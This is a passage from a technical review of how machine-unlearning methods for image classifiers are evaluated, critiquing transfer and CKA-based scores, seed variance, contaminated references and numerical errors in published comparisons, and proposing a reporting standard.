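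None of the seven unlearning methods fell inside the interval for retrained networks, although six had a forget accuracy of almost zero. The closest, POUR-D, had a CKA similarity of 0.63 with the retrained networks, compared with 0.58 for the original model. SCRUB, at 0.52, was less similar to them than the original model was. On retained images, the gaps were often smaller, and the result for POUR-P was inconclusive. Yong and colleagues conclude that a model outside the interval differs from a retrained one, but they don't treat falling inside it as proof of a match.

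They also compared the directions in which unlearning and retraining moved the average features. This comparison is harder to interpret because the individual features of the original and retrained networks don't correspond, and because both movements start from the same point, which by itself can make them look alike.

In their relearning test, they fine-tuned the models on five images of the removed class and counted the epochs until test accuracy on that class reached 90%. Seven of the ten retrained networks reached 90% after 44 to 48 epochs, but by then their accuracy on the retained classes had fallen to between 36% and 58%. SSD, which weakens the weights most important to the forget set, took 25 to 35 epochs and kept about 80% accuracy on the retained classes. POUR-D succeeded in two of three runs, after 15 or 16 epochs. SCRUB took only four or five, but its accuracy on every other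 class was zero, so it had started to predict the removed class for every image. Amnesiac unlearning, an older method, never relearned the class. Some unlearned models are therefore easier to restore than retrained ones, but retraining doesn't prevent restoration.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tried to restore classes without any training. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of them active at a time. They identified the features most specific to the removed class and changed each one in the unlearned model to

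new value = unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value)

If a feature was 0 in the unlearned model and 1 in the original, the researchers set it to 10. They then ran the rest of the unlearned network and counted how often it predicted the removed class.

The networks were vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For eight of the twelve methods, restored accuracy exceeded 80% in at least one of the three layers tested, on both datasets. Retraining, one of the eight, started from the pretrained weights and reached 99.6% on CIFAR-10's birds. Jang and colleagues attribute this to features that survived from pretraining, and ImageNet-21K does contain many birds.

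These percentages are weaker evidence of leftover knowledge than they appear. The procedure copies information about each image from the original model and then amplifies it, so a restored prediction may depend more on the injected values than on what the unlearned encoder computed. The 99.6% figure looks especially suspicious because "bird" was never the correct answer while the retrained network was being fine-tuned. The test probably shows that the later layers can still turn strong bird features into the label "bird". The linear probes test more directly whether the earlier layers still produce those features.

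### Two aims under one name

Much of the disagreement over these scores comes from two different aims. One is to match the retrained model, so that the deleted images no longer influence the network. The other is to make the removed concept unusable, so that nobody can recognise it from the features. The k-NN gap and the IDI test for a match with the retrained model, so their ideal value is zero. Knowledge Retention tests whether the concept is still usable.

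Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, draw a related line. They use *untraining* for removing the influence of the particular examples in the forget set. They reserve *unlearning* for removing a whole concept or behaviour when the forget set contains only some examples of it. If A(D) is the model that training produces from dataset D, the targets are

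untraining: A(D without the forget set)

unlearning: A(D without every example of the concept)

The two definitions coincide when the forget set holds every example of the concept. Deleting a whole class comes close to this, so the target under both definitions is then the ordinary retrained model. Making the concept unusable is a stronger goal than either. Triantafillou and colleagues discuss it separately as concept erasure, where a method may guarantee success only against a chosen type of classifier, such as a linear one.

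They also leave out general abilities such as edge detection, because a model can learn them from so many different images that there may be no sensible set to remove. At least some of the features that make removed classes recoverable are of this kind.

### Forgetting across image styles

The difference between untraining and unlearning is clear when the forget set contains one style of a class. *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization* starts from a network trained on 26 DomainNet classes in four styles, then removes only the sketches of one class. The network assigns each image-label pair an "energy" and predicts the label with the lowest energy, so the method makes it forget a sketch of a tiger by raising the sketch's energy for "tiger".

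The table shows the error rate (%) on the forgotten class and the accuracy (%) on the retained classes after unlearning. Before unlearning, accuracy on the retained classes was about 96% in every case.

| Removed sketches | Method | Error on sketches | Error on the other three styles | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tigers | Retraining | 19.9 | 3.3 | 96.2 |
| Tigers | Gradient ascent | 100.0 | 100.0 | 85.3 |
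| Tigers | Energy method | 96.1 | 83.7 | 76.7 |
| Scissors | Retraining | 54.9 | 4.5 | 97.2 |
| Scissors | Gradient ascent | 100.0 | 100.0 | 72.4 |
| Scissors | Energy method | 100.0 | 99.2 | 77.2 |

The retrained network still recognises about 80% of tiger sketches because it learned about tigers from photographs, clip art and paintings, and this counts as successful untraining. Both unlearning methods make the network forget tigers almost everywhere, which is much closer to removing the concept than to retraining.

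The energy method includes a term that pushes forgetting towards similar images, so some of the spread is by design. Gradient ascent has no such term, yet its forgetting spreads further, which suggests that the shared encoder is a large part of the cause. General damage cannot explain all of the spread, because the network that misclassifies every tiger still classifies about 85% of the retained images correctly.

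Forgetting also spreads to other classes. Forgetting tiger sketches with the energy method cut accuracy on lions by 75%, and forgetting scissors cut accuracy on pliers by 46%. Forgetting lions, however, reduced accuracy on tigers by only 9%. The paper suggests that this spread could help remove a person's face along with its closest lookalikes, though the lookalikes may not want to be removed.

### Has a model that transfers too well failed?

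After the removal of the bird-like classes, Kim and colleagues' pseudo-labelled encoder beat the retrained one on CUB by 13 points. The argument that pseudo-labelling failed has four premises:

1. The retrained encoder shows what the retained images alone can teach about birds.
2. The unlearned encoder has better features for birds.
3. The advantage comes from the removed images.
4. The purpose of unlearning was to remove the influence of those images.

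Premise 1 is true only for one way of training. With a longer run or a different loss, the network might learn more about birds from the same retained images, so the retrained score isn't the highest possible. Methods that continue to train on retained images could exceed it for this reason. Pseudo-labelling doesn't use those images, so its advantage can't come from learning more from them.

The only evidence for Premise 2 is k-NN accuracy. A linear probe might show a smaller difference, but 13 points is a large gap to close.

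The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Pseudo-labelling's score lies between the retrained model's and the original's, which is what leftover bird features would produce. When an unlearned encoder scores higher than the original, leftover features cannot explain the whole advantage. A fair control would give the retrained model the same extra training on retained images. If its transfer improved as much, the removed images would not be responsible for the gain.

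If the aim is to match the retrained model, Premise 4 holds and pseudo-labelling has very probably failed on birds. Under that aim, a model can also fail by transferring *worse* than the retrained model, for example because it lacks features that retraining would have learned.

If the aim is to make the concept unusable, how to interpret high downstream accuracy depends on the dataset. CUB consists of birds, so high accuracy on it after birds are removed means that the concept is still usable. High accuracy on Office-Home is useful and is almost no evidence about birds. But even the retrained model reaches 23.9% on CUB, nearly fifty times better than guessing, so retraining would not count as success either.

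### Privacy, licences and prohibited concepts

When someone asks a face-recognition company to delete their photographs, Triantafillou and colleagues classify the request as untraining. On this view, retraining the encoder without the photographs fully complies, even if the new encoder handles that person's face well, because it learned about faces from other people. An unlearned encoder that does better on that face than the retrained one is a problem, because the advantage may come from the deleted photographs.

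A person who asks a company to delete their photographs probably wants it to stop recognising them, which is a reason to demand more than retraining. Even if the company retrains its encoder without those photographs, a few new ones may be enough for it to recognise the person again. Cai and colleagues' method, ERASE, addresses this by moving the features of a removed class onto the predicted features of the remaining classes, so that a new classifier can't tell them apart. Requiring this is hard to justify as part of a general duty to delete data, but it makes sense for a service that releases face features to others.

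Matching the retrained model does not guarantee the privacy of people whose data remains, either. In *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) prove that, for certain tasks, an attacker who controls very few data points can reconstruct almost the entire dataset by requesting deletions, even though the system imitates perfect retraining. The proof concerns specially chosen tasks and is not a demonstrated attack on image classifiers.

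The case for matching the retrained model is stronger in a licensing dispute. A furniture supplier that withdraws its photographs has a claim over those photographs but not over the idea of a chair, so the model's owner can fairly keep whatever the other images taught it. But unusually good transfer to furniture would support the supplier's complaint that the owner is still benefiting from the withdrawn images. The owner could reply that the advantage came from further training on licensed data, or that the licence covers copies of the pictures and not general features. The control experiment could test the first reply, but the second is a legal question. The answer may also differ for an artist's style. Triantafillou and colleagues treat removing particular copyrighted texts as untraining but removing an artistic style as unlearning, because a style extends beyond the examples in the forget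 set.

If nobody should be able to use the encoder to recognise a concept, any remaining ability to recognise it counts against the encoder, whether that ability came from the deleted images or from the rest of the data. Matching the retrained model is therefore the wrong target. Forgetting should also spread to other styles, because a ban that covers photographs but not sketches is easy to get around. Membership inference can't test for this because, as Triantafillou and colleagues point out, a model can pass on the forget set and still recognise the concept, having learned it from other examples.

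Making an encoder's features useless for learning a forgotten class may be impossible without serious damage, because useful general features let a new classifier learn unfamiliar classes. Pushing accuracy on one concept down to chance is likely to reduce accuracy on similar concepts, as it did with tigers and lions. Even a network that never saw the concept can often learn it from five images, though this somewhat weakens its other abilities. For a prohibited concept, restricting who can obtain the encoder may therefore protect against misuse better than any further unlearning.

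## How reliable the published comparisons are

Kim et al. and Lee et al. both removed 100 random classes from a ResNet-50 and followed almost the same protocol, yet their retrained models scored 36.9% and 40.9% on CUB. That 4-point difference is as large as many of the gaps the two papers use to rank methods. Gradient ascent's 10.4% is far below both retrained models' scores, so large effects like this one are reliable, but rankings among the methods that leave the encoder working are much less so.

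### Variation between retrained models

The two papers share two authors, and their original models are probably the same network. Both papers report 80.3% for the original model on Office-Home, and their CUB figures are close, at 43.4% and 43.0%. Both also report 76.1% test accuracy for it on the forget classes, which suggests that they removed the same 100 classes.

The difference therefore seems to come from the retraining. Lee and colleagues' retrained model classifies 84.5% of the retained training images correctly, while Kim and colleagues' model classifies 76.0% correctly. Both papers list 182 epochs, the same batch size and the same learning rate. A new random seed rarely changes training accuracy by 8 points, so the two training runs probably differed in some way that neither paper reports.

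The table shows Kim and colleagues' gaps on CUB, recalculated with the other paper's retrained model instead of their own. It leaves out the three methods whose encoders collapsed.

| Model | k-NN accuracy on CUB (%) | Gap from 36.9 (points) | Gap from 40.9 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 39.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| DUCK | 39.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 33.9 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| SCRUB | 42.2 | 5.3 | 1.3 |
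| SCAR | 42.8 | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 43.3 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| Original | 43.4 | 6.5 | 2.5 |

SCRUB moves from fourth place to first, and contrastive unlearning from third to last, behind even the original model.

Kim and colleagues' error bars are a poor guide to how much retrained models differ. They ran each algorithm five times and report a 95% interval of ±0.27 for the retrained model on CUB. But they also report the retrained model's CKA with itself on CUB as 100.0 ± 0.23. A model's CKA with itself is always exactly 100, so that interval should be zero. If they had instead compared separately retrained models, the average would very likely have been well below 100 (Yong and colleagues' ten retrained CIFAR-10 networks averaged 80). It is therefore unclear what varied between the five runs.

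The choice of test images adds some uncertainty. A single accuracy on CUB has a standard error of about 1 point, so the difference between two accuracies measured on separate samples has a standard error of about 1.4 points. A 4-point difference is nearly three times that, so the choice of test images is unlikely to explain all of it. It could explain why the two papers' retrained models differ by 1.1 points on CUB after the bird-like classes are removed. Those two models' ImageNet accuracies agree to within a tenth of a point, and they may well be the same network.

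The score also depends on which classes are drawn for the random forget set. The number of bird classes among 100 random classes averages about six, with a standard deviation of 2.2, so one draw could easily have three birds and another nine. Removing the related classes lowers the CUB score by about 13 points more than removing random ones. If that loss grew evenly with the number of birds removed, a typical draw would shift the score by about half a point. Neither paper describes repeating the test with other draws.

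*RULER* (2026), which proposes a way to verify unlearning from a model's features, repeated its tests with five additional forget sets for each condition on ten datasets, training a new reference model each time. Results varied most for small forget sets: the standard deviation of one score reached 0.112 for sets of 12 images or fewer, but was at most 0.015 for sets of 1,000 or more. An ImageNet forget set has about 128,000 images, which is reassuring, but transfer to CUB probably depends more on the few bird classes in the set than on its number of images.

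### How many training runs a comparison needs

Researchers often train one original model and run each unlearning method on it several times. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, showed why this is not enough. If a study trains I original models and unlearns each one J times, the variance of its average result is

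(1/I) × (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J)

Here σ²_train is the variance due to training the original model and σ²_unlearn is the variance due to unlearning it. Adding unlearning runs shrinks only the second term.

One study trained 75 ResNet-18 networks and ran unlearning ten times on each to estimate how much results vary between trained models and between unlearning runs on the same model. For UNSIR's forget accuracy, the variance averaged 38.6 between models and 22.9 between runs. With these variances, the standard error would be 6.4 percentage points for one trained model with ten unlearning runs, and 2.5 for ten trained models with one run each. For random labelling, both variances were practically zero, so the number of models a study needs depends heavily on the unlearning method.

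*SUPREME* (Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues, 2026) used ten seeds and retrained the reference model for each one. When whole identities were removed from a face dataset, random labelling matched the retrained model's forget accuracy every time. Fine-tuning a vision transformer was much less predictable, with accuracy on the retained identities averaging 22.7 points below the retrained model's and a standard deviation of 23.5. Removing random photographs produced even larger spreads, up to 38 points in forget accuracy, but those forget sets held only about 18 images, so each image counted for more than five points.

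Neither study measured transfer to new datasets. Lanyon and colleagues also found that retrained models usually varied less than unlearned ones, so a 4-point difference between two retrained models may be unusual. That difference, taken at face value, implies a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. Estimating the average CUB score to within 1 point would then take 31 retrained models by Lanyon and colleagues' sample-size formula. If the true standard deviation is 1 point, four would be enough.

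### Tuning can reverse a result

The results for contrastive unlearning conflict even more. Kim and colleagues reused the settings they had used to remove the same number of randomly chosen classes, while Lee and colleagues searched for their own settings. The last column shows how much of the drop on CUB caused by retraining the method reproduced, as a fraction, where 1 means it matched retraining.

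| Experiment | Unlearned model on CUB (%) | Retrained model on CUB (%) | Test accuracy on retained classes (%) | Share of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, 100 related classes | 13.7 | 23.9 | 46.2 | 1.52 |
| Kim, 200 related classes | 28.2 | 19.1 | 73.5 | 0.63 |
| Kim, 300 related classes | 29.9 | 14.0 | 74.9 | 0.46 |
| Lee, 100 related classes | 46.7 | 22.8 | 73.5 | −0.18 |

Depending on the row of the table, contrastive unlearning removes far too much, about half as much as retraining does, or nothing. The excessive removal was probably caused by the settings used for 100 classes, because the method did much less damage when Kim and colleagues removed two or three times as many related classes. They instead took the excessive removal as evidence that the method is weak when the removed classes are related to the downstream task. Accuracy on the retained classes had also fallen to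 46.2% in the 100-class run, so an ordinary accuracy check would have exposed the problem.

Kim and colleagues tested how sensitive pseudo-labelling and DUCK are to the learning rate and number of epochs, and found that scores changed little near the chosen values. However, these are two of the most stable methods, so the test provides little evidence about contrastive unlearning or SCRUB.

Both papers also tuned the methods on the same scores they used to rank them. These scores depend on the retrained model, which someone who needs unlearning would not have. Picking the best of several noisy results makes every method look a little better than it is, especially one that was tuned for longer.

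Coding errors can have similar effects. Lanyon and colleagues found that the reference code for SSD miscalculated how important each weight was to the forget set. Correcting the error without changing the settings raised the variance of forget accuracy across trained models from 0.1 to 455 (a standard deviation of about 21 points).

### References that have already seen the classes

Lee and colleagues' Swin-Tiny models started from ImageNet-21K weights, so the "retrained" model was very likely also trained on the removed classes. Its CUB score, 74.39%, is the same as the original model's.

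Leaving the model unchanged is the best strategy when methods are judged against such a reference. The original Swin-Tiny has gaps of 0.7, 0.0 and 0.2 points on Office-Home, CUB and DomainNet-126, and none of the ten unlearning methods has a smaller gap on any of the three.

Training a small model from scratch avoids the contamination, but its features may transfer too poorly to test, as happened with Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-100 encoders (about 5% or less). Dolgova and colleagues got good transfer with CIFAR-100 models, but those models started from ImageNet-21K weights. A meaningful test therefore needs either a large source dataset and a reference trained from scratch, or pretraining data that also excludes the removed classes. Of the experiments with these three downstream datasets, only those with ResNet-50 on ImageNet qualify.

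### Kim and colleagues' combined scores

Kim and colleagues call their output score AGL, their feature score AGR and the harmonic mean of the two H-LR:

AGL = (1 − g₁)(1 − g₂)(1 − g₃)(1 − g₄)

AGR = (1 − k-NN gap) × CKA

H-LR = 2 / (1/AGL + 1/AGR)

Each g is one of the four gaps in forget or retain accuracy, expressed as a fraction, and CKA is measured against the retrained model. After random removal, the k-NN gap and CKA are averages over the three downstream datasets.

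The k-NN gap has little influence on AGR. For the six methods whose encoders did not collapse, the average gap after random removal was between 1.2 and 3.8 points, so the first factor in AGR stays between 0.96 and 0.99. CKA ranges from 0.62 to 0.87 and accounts for almost all of the variation in their AGR scores. Ranking the six by CKA alone gives the same order as ranking them by AGR, except that DUCK and pseudo-labelling swap places. The gap matters only when the features collapse, and CKA is already close to zero in those cases.

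AGR scores transfer by comparing a model's gap with 100 points rather than with the drop that retraining causes. When the bird-like classes are removed, the original model's gap on CUB is 19.5 points, which is the full drop from retraining, but AGR still gives that model 0.805 out of 1 for transfer.

H-LR has a more serious weakness. Suppose someone leaves the original encoder untouched and edits only the head until all four accuracies match the retrained model's. AGL is then 1, AGR is 0.81 and H-LR is 0.90, the same H-LR as DUCK, the best method in Kim and colleagues' comparison. H-LR is meant to expose unlearning that changes only the head, yet this model would tie for first place. With the bird-like classes removed, the same edit would score 0.72, compared with 0.77 for DUCK and pseudo-labelling, so the harder test helps only a little.

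### A score that the retrained model loses

Lee and colleagues combine nine numbers, each on a scale where 100 is best, into a harmonic mean:

H-Mean = 9 / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/s₉)

The paper does not report this score for the retrained model. The value in the table was calculated using the paper's formula and its published results for the removal of 100 random classes.

| Component | How it is scored | Retrained | Erase at the Core |
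|---|---|---|---|
| Forget accuracy, training images | 100 − accuracy | 100 | 100 |
| Forget accuracy, test images | 100 − accuracy | 100 | 100 |
| Retain accuracy, training images | accuracy | 84.5 | 72.6 |
| Retain accuracy, test images | accuracy | 77.6 | 73.8 |
| CKA with the original model | 100 − CKA | 13.8 | 61.3 |
| Office-Home | 100 − k-NN gap | 100 | 98.5 |
| CUB | 100 − k-NN gap | 100 | 96.0 |
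| DomainNet-126 | 100 − k-NN gap | 100 | 97.8 |
| Information Difference Index (IDI) | 100 × (1 − absolute IDI), at least 10 | 100 | 94.9 |
| **Harmonic mean** | | **57.3** | **85.8** |

The retrained model, which is the standard for successful unlearning, has a harmonic mean of 57.3 across the nine values (9 divided by 0.1571, the sum of their reciprocals). It would rank fifth, behind Erase at the Core, contrastive unlearning (70.7), SCRUB (66.3) and SalUn (59.6). SalUn's model still classifies 23% of the forget images correctly and has lost about half its accuracy on the retained images.

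The cause is the CKA component, which rewards distance from the original model without limit. Retraining leaves the features fairly similar to the original's, with a CKA of 86.2, so the retrained model gets only 13.8 for this component. A harmonic mean depends heavily on its lowest values, and this one supplies almost half of the retrained model's sum. The same calculation puts the retrained model below Erase at the Core in all of Lee and colleagues' other experiments:

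| Experiment | Retrained | Erase at the Core |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, bird-like classes removed | 67.3 | 70.0 |
| Swin-Tiny, random classes removed | 50.4 | 62.5 |
| CIFAR-100, six components without k-NN | 66.7 | 71.2 |

A small change to the formula would correct this. If the component measured the gap between a model's CKA with the original and the retrained model's 86.2, the retrained model would score 95.0 after random removal. Contrastive unlearning would score 84.5, Erase at the Core 83.6 and DUCK 81.5. Erase at the Core's 15-point lead over contrastive unlearning therefore comes entirely from changing the features more than retraining does.

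Transfer also has little influence on the harmonic mean here. After Erase at the Core removes the bird-like classes, its CUB score differs from the retrained model's by 22.6 points. Matching that score exactly would have raised its harmonic mean only from 70.0 to 71.6.

### How far CKA can be trusted

AGR and the harmonic mean both depend mainly on CKA, which can change a lot even when the features remain just as useful. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023) found in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that CKA is often easy to manipulate without substantially changing how the models behave. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an extreme case in which moving a single image's features reduced the CKA between two otherwise identical representations almost to zero.

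A single outlier can bring CKA close to zero even when two encoders separate the classes equally well. Suppose one encoder gives 500 gulls the value 1 and 500 sparrows the value −1, and a second does the same except that it gives one gull an enormous positive value. A threshold at zero separates the species perfectly in both. But as that value grows, the CKA between the two encoders approaches 1/999, or about 0.001.

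Noise can have a similar effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that strong irrelevant noise can lower the CKA of otherwise identical representations to about √(k/P), where k is the number of dimensions the representation occupies and P is the number of images. For 10 dimensions and 1,000 images, this is about 0.1. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that linear CKA is also sensitive to duplicated, redundant or unequally scaled features.

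A low CKA is weak evidence that a network has forgotten something. For example, Erase at the Core changed the features greatly in random removal without making them worse for identifying birds.

*POUR* justifies its use of CKA partly by proving that CKA changes little under mild distortions, but unlearning can cause larger ones. It also argues that similarities between images are far more stable across random seeds than individual features are, which is a good reason to prefer CKA to comparing features one by one. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tested similarity measures by how well they tracked differences in function, such as probe accuracy. In its language experiments, CKA did better than PWCCA, a measure based on canonical correlations.

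High CKA values also need a reference point. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out that CKA values have no intuitive meaning. Kim and colleagues use 100 as the ideal in their tables, but a second retrained model would almost certainly not reach it. Kornblith and colleagues found that the CKA between independently trained networks rises towards 1 as the networks get wider, so the realistic maximum depends on the architecture. Without a second retrained model, nobody can tell whether pseudo-labelling's 84.7 on CUB is a clear failure or about as close as another retrained model would get.

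### Apparent errors in the published numbers

Both preprints contain numbers that look wrong. The most important is the original model's accuracy on DomainNet-126, which is 84.0% in Kim and colleagues' paper and 72.7% in Lee and colleagues'. The lower value is very likely the mistake, because the two papers agree closely on the original model's other results, and methods that barely change the encoder score between 83% and 84% in Lee and colleagues' own table. Lee and colleagues used the 72.7% to calculate the original model's gaps of 10.4 and 9.1 points, which makes the original model look much further from the retrained one than it probably is.

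Kim and colleagues give SCAR's AGR as 0.94 in one table and 0.64 in another. Their formula gives 0.64. The printed formula for AGL includes the test images of the forget classes twice and omits those of the retained classes. It would give gradient ascent 0.34, while the correct version gives the published 0.12, so the calculation itself seems right. Kim and colleagues also write that pseudo-labelling has the best H-LR, but their table lists 0.89 for pseudo-labelling and 0.90 for DUCK.

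Two other values look suspicious but are not provably wrong. Fine-tuning scores 34.5% on CUB after removing 100 related classes and 35.8% after removing 300, but 16.3% after removing 200. DUCK scores 82.7% and 82.5% on DomainNet-126 after removing 100 and 300 random classes, but 70.6% after removing 200. These figures are worth checking against the journal version before anyone relies on them.

### A reporting standard

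Most of these faults are avoidable. A study that compares unlearning methods by transfer should do the following:

1. Train at least five pairs of original and retrained models, with a new seed for each pair and, in random removal, a new draw of classes. Report how much the retrained models differ from each other, and treat smaller differences between methods as ties. Five pairs of ResNet-50s would take about five weeks on a single RTX 4090. A ResNet-18 takes about an hour per model with a fast training pipeline, as in Jia and colleagues' experiments.
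2. Keep the removed classes out of pretraining. Before ranking any methods, check that retraining changes downstream accuracy by clearly more than the variation between retrained models.
3. Publish the accuracies of the original, retrained and unlearned models along with signed differences, the list of removed classes and the downstream split.
4. Choose settings on one forget set and report results on another, with the same search budget for every method. Include accuracy on the retained classes, so that readers can recognise a badly tuned run.
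5. Report CKA with the retrained model, using the debiased version that Murphy and colleagues recommend, next to the CKA between two retrained models.
6. Test any combined score on the retrained model, the original model, and the original encoder with an edited head. The retrained model should come first, and the other two should score far below it.
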